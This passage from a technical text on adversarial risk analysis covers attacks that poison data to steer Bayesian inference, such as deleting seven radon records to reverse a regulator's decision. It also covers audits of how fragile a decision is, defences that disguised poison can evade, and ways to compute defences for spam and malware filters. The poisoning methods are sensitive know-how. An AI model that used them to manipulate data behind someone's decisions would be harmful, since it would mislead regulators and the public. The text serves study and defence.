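An attacker seldom cares about the whole posterior. The fraudster only wants the bank to reject the new check, yet the method above requires him to specify an entire distribution for the catch rate. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, remove this requirement. They replace the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the averages that two distributions give to any function in a chosen set. If the attacker cares only about certain quantities $h_j(\beta)$ and wants their averages to be $m_j$, his objective becomes

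$$\min_w\ \sum_j\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h_j(\beta)]-m_j\big)^2.$$

The attacker can use the same form to try to make the defender choose a particular action $d_A$. For each other action $d_k$, let $g_k(\beta)=u_D(d_k,\beta)-u_D(d_A,\beta)$ be the utility she would gain by choosing $d_k$ instead. She chooses $d_A$ if every $g_k$ has a negative average, so he sets a slightly negative target for each average. In the bank's case, the only $g_k$ is the catch rate minus 0.5, so the fraudster needs to consider only the posterior mean of the catch rate.

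The new objective is generally not convex, so a search may stop at an attack that is only locally optimal. Targeting a single quantity can also change others. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two correlated features, an attack meant to move one coefficient from about 2 to 0 succeeded with 100 changes, but it also moved the other coefficient from −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that specified the whole posterior kept the second coefficient near −0.6 but lowered the first only to about 0.5.

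This attack can also target uncertainty. On the same simulated data, 100 changes increased the variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28. The mean stayed within about 0.15 of its original value, so a defender who looked only at the mean would notice little.

The first real data set consists of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. A regulator might use them to restrict building on land that floods often, because such land has more zinc. In the original data, the estimated effect of frequent flooding is 0.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deletes 20 samples, the estimate falls to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

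A simpler attack deleted the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for a flooding effect. It left the estimate at 0.27, with an interval entirely above zero. The better attack also deleted 20 samples, but only eight were the same. A defender who checks only for suspicious gaps among the most extreme records would therefore miss much of what a good attacker removes.

The second data set has radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to require work costing 2,000 on a new home in Lake County. According to the original data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should require the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete records from any other county. Seven deletions lower the expected health cost to 1,976 and reverse the decision.

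Deleting homes elsewhere works because the model pools information across counties, which normally improves the estimate for a county with few measurements. Here the deletions lowered both the predicted radon level in Lake County and the predicted variation between homes. With less variation, the model predicts fewer very high readings, which account for a large part of the expected cost.

Seven homes are less than 1% of the data, but the example favours the attacker. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was already close, and they assumed that the developer knows the data, the model, the prior and the regulator's utilities. The experiment shows that poisoning a few records can reverse a close decision, but it doesn't measure how common such close decisions are.

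### Auditing a decision

A defender can run the same attack on her own data to find out how few deletions would change her decision. If it would take 200 deletions and nobody could remove more than 20 records unnoticed, she does not need to forecast a deletion attack. If it would take seven, the forecast matters, and she has good reason to check where her records came from.

Statisticians already had a quick version of this audit. In 2020 Broderick, Giordano and Meager asked how small a share of the data one would have to drop to reverse a conclusion. Their method scores every record once and drops those with the highest scores. For a Bayesian model, the corresponding score is the rate at which a posterior average changes with a record's weight:

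$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h(\beta)]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(h(\beta),\log p(t_i\mid\beta)\big).$$

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues use posterior averages in a similar way to trace a neural network's behaviour to its training data, because the standard calculation is intractable for large models.

A single round of scoring becomes less accurate as more samples are deleted. In the bank's original records, the rate for each catch is 0.019, so deleting five should lower the mean from 0.59 to 0.498, but it actually falls to 0.471. On the Meuse data, an attack that scored the samples only once did not bring the flooding effect to zero, even with 40 deletions. The methods that recalculated the scores and then rounded the weights came close with 20.

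If the audit finds seven deletions that reverse the decision, the decision is certainly that fragile, but failing to find them doesn't rule them out, because a better search might succeed. In the radon example, the search failed with six deletions, which left the two options about equal, but it tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of six.

A defender must also choose an audit that suits the attack she fears. Deleting records from $\mathcal{T}'$ shows what would happen if some of them were false. To guard against an attacker who has already deleted records, she must add plausible ones. If the bank added two catches to its 7 in 15, the mean would rise to 0.53 and its decision would reverse. This shows that the five missing records could matter, but not that anyone tampered with the data, because untampered records can also give a result close to a threshold.

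### Defences with and without a model of the poisoner

Most defences against poisoning look for records that do not fit, without modelling who might have planted them or why. TRIM repeatedly fits a regression and keeps the records with the smallest errors. Huber regression keeps all the records but limits the influence of large errors. SEVER removes records that pull the fitted model unusually hard in one direction. These methods can work well against crude poisoning.

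*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) finds that all three defences fail against poison that resembles clean data. With enough of this poison, the fitted model follows it so closely that clean records can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a defence that removes the worst-fitting records removes good data. Some defences also require the defender to specify in advance what share of the data is poisoned. The paper proposes BayesClean, which does not need this figure. It fits a Bayesian regression and rejects records that fall outside an interval around the mean prediction. It performs better than the other defences when the poison is well disguised and plentiful.

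But none of these defences can restore a missing record. The bank's 15 remaining results are all genuine, so a filter has nothing to reject. Removing duplicates would not help either, because the bank's records say only "caught" or "missed", and it would be left with one of each. Carreau and colleagues point out that real data often contain genuine duplicates, and that their attack also works with deletions alone, which are much harder to detect.

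A defender who models the poisoner can handle deletions, because she considers data sets that contain records she does not have. She can also account for his aims, as the bank did when it recognised that 7 in 15 was exactly the result a fraudster would leave. But her decision then depends on her forecast of his behaviour. To adopt the check, the bank needed a prior suspicion of 2% if it assumed one kind of fraudster and 24% if it assumed the other.

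Hardly anyone has tested a defence of this kind. Rios Insua and colleagues include both attacks in their general diagram but set $a_T$ to the identity in their worked application. Carreau and colleagues name a 2021 paper by Gonzalez Ortega and others, on hypothesis testing in the presence of adversaries, as one of the few statistical works to consider deliberate alteration of data. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) suggests treating the attacker's target as uncertain, deriving the resulting distribution of altered data sets, and using it to revise the prior, but leaves this for future work. Naveiro and colleagues (2026) write that the Bayesian defences that model an attacker deal with evasion, and propose extending them to poisoning, using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

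The experiments on posterior steering show what an informed attacker can do to a defender who does not suspect an attack. They do not test how much of the damage she could undo by predicting the attack. To find out, she would have to solve the attacker's problem for each original data set she considers possible, drawing new posterior samples at every step.

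## Computing the optimal defence when the diagram is large

A defender who forecasts attacks has a lot to compute, even with clean training data. Banks and colleagues criticise equilibrium methods as often impractical beyond toy problems, but accept that adversarial risk analysis can require equally complex calculations.

### What it costs to label one message

The defender estimates how likely an attacker is to turn a possible original into the message she received by simulating $K$ attackers who start from that original and counting how many produce the message. Naveiro and colleagues give the computation needed to label a message as $K\cdot|\mathcal{X}'|\cdot G$, where $|\mathcal{X}'|$ is the number of possible originals and $G$ is the computation needed to simulate one attacker. $G$ can grow with the number of options the attacker has, because the simulation compares all of them.

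An attacker who can add or remove any of $n$ words can turn a message into any of $2^n$ messages. Even if he can only add words, the computation grows quickly with the number of words he may add. Suppose a message contains ten of the 54 words in the spam filter, and the defender simulates 1,000 attackers for each original message, as Naveiro and colleagues did.

| Words he may add | Possible originals | Options per simulated attacker | Expected utilities to compute |
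|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 11 | 45 or 46 | 505,000 |
| At most 2 | 56 | 991 to 1,082 | 60 million |
| Any number | 1,024 | $2^{44}$ to $2^{54}$ | about $10^{21}$ |

The simplest remedy is to restrict the attacks that the model allows. If the attacker adds at most $k$ words, the number of possible originals grows only like $n^k$. The defender can also assume that he cannot alter certain words, or that each extra word lowers his utility so much that he never adds many. These assumptions may be wrong. If she allows for two added words and he adds three, the true original is missing from her sum.

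### Sampling the originals

The defender flags a message if the weighted sum over its possible spam originals exceeds a threshold $t$. To estimate this sum, she could draw random spam messages from her trained model, but very few of them could have become the message in front of her. Importance sampling concentrates the draws where they matter and corrects for having done so. Naveiro and colleagues draw only possible originals, in proportion to how common each one is in spam, and estimate the sum as

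$$\tilde I=\frac{Q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x'\mid x_i,\text{spam}),\qquad Q=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

Calculating $Q$ directly still requires listing every possible original, but looking up a probability takes far less computation than simulating 1,000 attackers. If the attacker can add any number of words, naive Bayes gives $Q$ without a list, as the probability that a spam message contains none of the words missing from $x'$.

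The defender can also stop sampling early. After $m$ draws she has an estimate $\tilde I_m$ and a measure of its uncertainty $\tilde\Delta_m$, and she flags the message at once if $\tilde I_m-2\tilde\Delta_m>t$. She has no matching rule for passing a message early, so every message she passes takes the full sample. The published formula for $\tilde\Delta_m$ measures the spread of the individual terms instead of the spread of their average, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. If she follows the formula literally, she therefore stops later than she needs to.

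Naveiro and colleagues tested this on attacked mail with at most one added word. The speed-ups are relative to the running time of the full calculation.

| Share of originals sampled | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.919 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 1 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.912 | 0.174 | 0.032 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| Half | 0.905 | 0.199 | 0.027 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
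| A quarter | 0.885 | 0.260 | 0.021 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| A tenth | 0.841 | 0.370 | 0.016 | – | – |

Sampling half the originals loses little accuracy, and sampling even a tenth gives higher accuracy than the undefended filter's 0.761. Small samples mainly cause the filter to miss spam, as expected from a rule that flags a message only if the estimate clears the threshold by a margin.

The mean speed-up is much larger than the median because the filter flags some messages after only a few draws. But the mean overstates the time saved on a whole mailbox because it is an average of ratios. Suppose all messages originally took equally long, and half are now processed twice as fast and the other half 8.6 times as fast. The mean speed-up is 5.3, but the whole mailbox takes about 31% of the original time, a speed-up of only 3.2.

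Because each term in the sum is a separate simulation, several processors can share the work. With half the originals sampled and no early stopping, a 16-core processor was 4.9 times faster on average. The speedup was below 16, which may be because a message with at most one added word has few possible originals to share out. A defender could also split the simulated attackers for each original between processors. To save more computation, Naveiro and colleagues suggest computing some of the weights carefully and fitting a regression to predict the rest.

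### Accepting near matches

Approximate Bayesian computation needs no list of possible originals. In the version that Gallego and colleagues use, the defender repeats three steps:

1. She draws an original input from her model of clean data, and then a label for it.
2. If the label is malicious, she draws one attacker's utilities and beliefs and applies his best alteration. Otherwise she leaves the input alone.
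3. She keeps the original if the result $\tilde x'$ is close enough to the input $x'$ that she received.

If she accepts only exact matches, the originals she keeps follow the correct distribution $p(x\mid x')$. But each one takes $1/p(x')$ tries on average, and 76 binary features give about $7.6\times10^{22}$ possible inputs. Gallego and colleagues therefore compare a few summary statistics $s$ and accept an original if the distance $\phi(s(\tilde x'),s(x'))$ is within a chosen tolerance.

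For the malware classifier, the summary statistics were the 12 features with the largest coefficients. If the distance counts mismatched features, a tolerance of 1 accepts 13 of the 4,096 possible patterns and a tolerance of 2 accepts 79. With a tolerance of 2, five accepted originals were enough to beat the undefended classifier, and accepting more soon stopped improving accuracy. A lower tolerance gave higher accuracy but took longer.

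With a tolerance of 1, the defence reached 66% accuracy on attacked programs, close to the ordinary classifier's 68% on clean ones. A defence that needed less computation, because it treated every program one feature away as an equally likely original, did no better than having no defence, so simulating the attacker was worth the extra computation in this test.

Under this approximation, an accepted original may differ from the received program in any of the 64 features outside the summary, so the defender partly averages over programs that only resemble the received one. The procedure also discards the label drawn in each try. Keeping the labels of the accepted tries would correct her average for what the attack reveals about the label, without adding computation to each try, but five labels would be too few for a stable estimate.

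### Sampling decisions and outcomes together

A defender labelling a message has only a few labels to compare, but one who announces a filter in advance may have thousands of possible defences. Direct simulation must forecast the attack and estimate the expected utility separately for each defence. With 40 defences, 31 possible attacks, 1,000 simulated attackers and 100 simulated outcomes for each attack, this takes about 124 million random draws.

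Augmented probability simulation treats the defender's own decision as random and samples it together with the attack and the outcome. Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua introduced it in 1999 for a single decision maker. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, extended it to a defender whose attacker sees her choice. For a decision $d$, attack $a$ and outcome $s$, they sample from

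$$\pi(d,a,s)\propto u_D(d,s)\,p_D(s\mid d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d).$$

Summing over attacks and outcomes leaves a distribution over $d$ that is proportional to expected utility, so the best decision is the one that appears most often. The defender doesn't need to estimate each decision's expected utility separately.

To draw the samples, she starts with a decision and a simulated outcome. At each step she proposes another decision $\tilde d$, simulates an attacker's response to it, and draws an outcome $\tilde s$. She moves to the new decision with probability $\min\{1,u_D(\tilde d,\tilde s)/u_D(d,s)\}$ and otherwise counts the old one again. She simulates the attacker's response by drawing his utilities and beliefs and running a similar sampler over his possible attacks.

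Suppose the defender forecasts that 70% of spammers will adapt if she announces that she will flag mail without the good word. That filter would then label 46.8% of messages correctly, compared with 60% for passing everything. Under 0-1 utility, each step of the sampler proposes the other filter, simulates one message and the spammer's response, and switches if the other filter labels the message correctly. Over many steps, the filter that passes everything makes up $0.60/(0.60+0.468)\approx56\%$ of the samples, and the flagging filter makes up the other 44%.

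With shares this close, she needs many samples to be sure which filter is better. Ekin and colleagues widen the gap between the shares by drawing $H$ independent copies of the outcome for each decision and multiplying their utilities, which raises the expected utility to the power $H$. With ten copies, the shares become about 92% and 8%.

However, the sampler then moves much less often. Under 0-1 utility, the proposed filter must label all ten simulated messages correctly before the sampler switches to it, so moving to the better filter takes about 165 proposals on average and leaving it takes about 2,000. The defender can reduce this problem by treating a large batch of messages as one outcome and using the share labelled correctly as its utility. Ekin and colleagues also raise $H$ gradually, so that the sampler can explore before it settles.

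The proof that the method converges requires positive utilities. The defender can always add a constant to make them positive without changing the best decision, but this makes the shares more equal. If a correct label is worth 2 and a wrong one is worth 1, the shares become 52% and 48%.

### How much time it saves

Ekin and colleagues compared the two methods on a game in which each agent decides what share of its resources to spend on defending or attacking a server. They increased the number of samples until 90% of repeated runs found the best decision.

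| Spacing between options | Options per agent | Direct simulation | Augmented simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.007 s | 0.240 s |
| 0.01 | 101 | 13.479 s | 2.461 s |

Direct simulation was faster on the coarse grid and slower on the fine one. With a spacing of 0.001, it gave no stable answer even with 10 million simulated outcomes per defence. The times leave out much of the computation in adversarial risk analysis, because the defender in this test knew the attacker's utilities and beliefs and did not have to simulate many possible attackers.

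The method of Ekin and colleagues needed more samples, and more copies in each, when the grid was finer. Between the two tests, the number of samples for the defender's decision rose from 60 to 300 and the number of copies in each from 900 to 6,000. Ekin and colleagues say that the method's complexity does not depend on the number of options, but that is true only of a single sample with a fixed number of copies.

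The method needs so many copies because good decisions often have almost the same expected utility. For example, the announced filter that flags a random third of mail without the word is right 62% of the time, and one that flags 30% of such mail is right 61.98% of the time. The defender would need about 47 million independent simulated messages per filter to tell them apart by direct simulation. With 6,000 copies, the better filter would appear about seven times as often as the other. A defender who cares only about accuracy would gain little from knowing which is better.

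Small differences in expected utility matter more if the options have other advantages. In another test, an organisation chose among 40 levels of protection against a competitor who could flood its website with traffic for up to 30 days. The forecast was a 30-day attack if the organisation bought no protection, a mixture of long and short attacks if it bought 10 gigabits per second, and no attack if it bought 15. All higher levels had similar expected utilities. The sampler picked 15, the cheapest level expected to deter the competitor, only after Ekin and colleagues raised the power.

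Fast solutions also let a defender check her assumptions. For a game with ten security protocols, Ekin and colleagues found the best one for a known attacker, then solved the game again for 10,000 slightly different attackers. The original choice was best in only 25% of cases. The next, safer protocol, which adversarial risk analysis also recommended, was best in 42%.

These applications are all security games. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that augmented simulation could combine the forecast and the labelling of a message in one stage, but they leave this for later work. It would mainly help with the attacker's side, since the defender has only two labels to choose from. But there are $2^{44}$ possible attacks, so few would appear more than once in a sample, and counting how often each appears would not identify the best one. For very large sets of options, Ekin and colleagues suggest gradually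 raising the power.

### Several rounds of attack and retraining

A real defender retrains her filter, spammers adapt, and she retrains it again. Each early decision affects what both agents know later. Suppose she announces a filter every month, and one option is a filter that flags mail without the word. She thinks two outcomes are equally likely: either no spammer will adapt to that filter, or 80% will. If she had only one month to consider, she should pass everything, because the flagging filter would be right 57.6% of the time on average.

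Over two months, she does better to start by flagging. She can then tell whether spammers have adapted from the share of mail that arrives with the word, which will be 69% if they have and 40% if they haven't. If they haven't adapted, she keeps the filter in the second month and is right 72% of the time. If they have, she passes everything and is right 60% of the time. Her average over the two months is 61.8%. If she passed everything in the first month, she would learn nothing, because spammers would have no reason to add the word. An information arc from the first month's mail to the second filter represents her opportunity to learn.

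The attacker can plan ahead too. Suppose a single large spammer gains 1 in each month that his mail gets through, and loses 1.2 by adding the word. He would not add it for one month's gain. But if adding it makes the defender let all mail through in the second month, he loses 0.2 in the first month and gains 1 in the second. The defender therefore has to forecast his decisions as a plan, and her own plan has to cover every history she might observe. With three filters and ten distinguishable levels of incoming mail, there are 30 histories after one month and 24 million after five.

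In 2019, Gonzalez Ortega and colleagues gave an algorithm for two-agent diagrams with several decisions per agent, and applied it to discrete problems. In classification, each agent decides only once, so Naveiro and colleagues did not need the algorithm's graph-theoretic part. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* uses augmented simulation to extend the approach to continuous quantities.

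Its main example is a disinformation campaign during a pandemic. The defending country invests in countering disinformation ($d_1$) while the attacking country invests in spreading it ($a_1$). The attacker learns $d_1$ and chooses the campaign's intensity ($a_2$). The defender observes $a_2$, recognises to some extent that she is under attack ($s_1$), and chooses her response ($d_2$). The number of people affected ($s_2$) helps determine both agents' utilities.

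The defender solves her decision problem backwards in two rounds of augmented simulation. In the first, she finds the best response $d_2$ for each combination of $d_1$, $a_2$ and $s_1$, and stores its expected utility. In the second, she uses the stored values as utilities to find the best initial investment $d_1$. She only has to store the values, because she can compute the response once she knows which combination has occurred.

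She forecasts $a_1$ and $a_2$ by solving the attacker's problem in the same way for many simulated attackers, treating her own decisions as chance nodes. Here she does need his actual choice of $a_2$ in each situation, because it becomes part of her forecast. The method assumes that he does not model her as a strategic opponent. She can still give the simulated attackers beliefs about how her later decisions depend on what she sees, which is enough to represent the spammer who plans two months ahead.

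In general, a game with $n$ rounds of simultaneous decisions needs $n$ such simulations for the defender and $n$ for the attacker. Each simulation may have to cover every combination of earlier choices and observations that its decision depends on, so this count understates the difficulty.

The same paper says that reinforcement learning under threats, where a system learns by trial and error while an adversary interferes, could fit this form. Monthly retraining would also fit, with a filter, an attack and a batch of mail in each round. But a neural network may have millions of parameters, and finding the most frequent setting in a sample of parameter settings would be infeasible. The defender would instead have to choose among a small number of training procedures, and each simulated round would include training a network.
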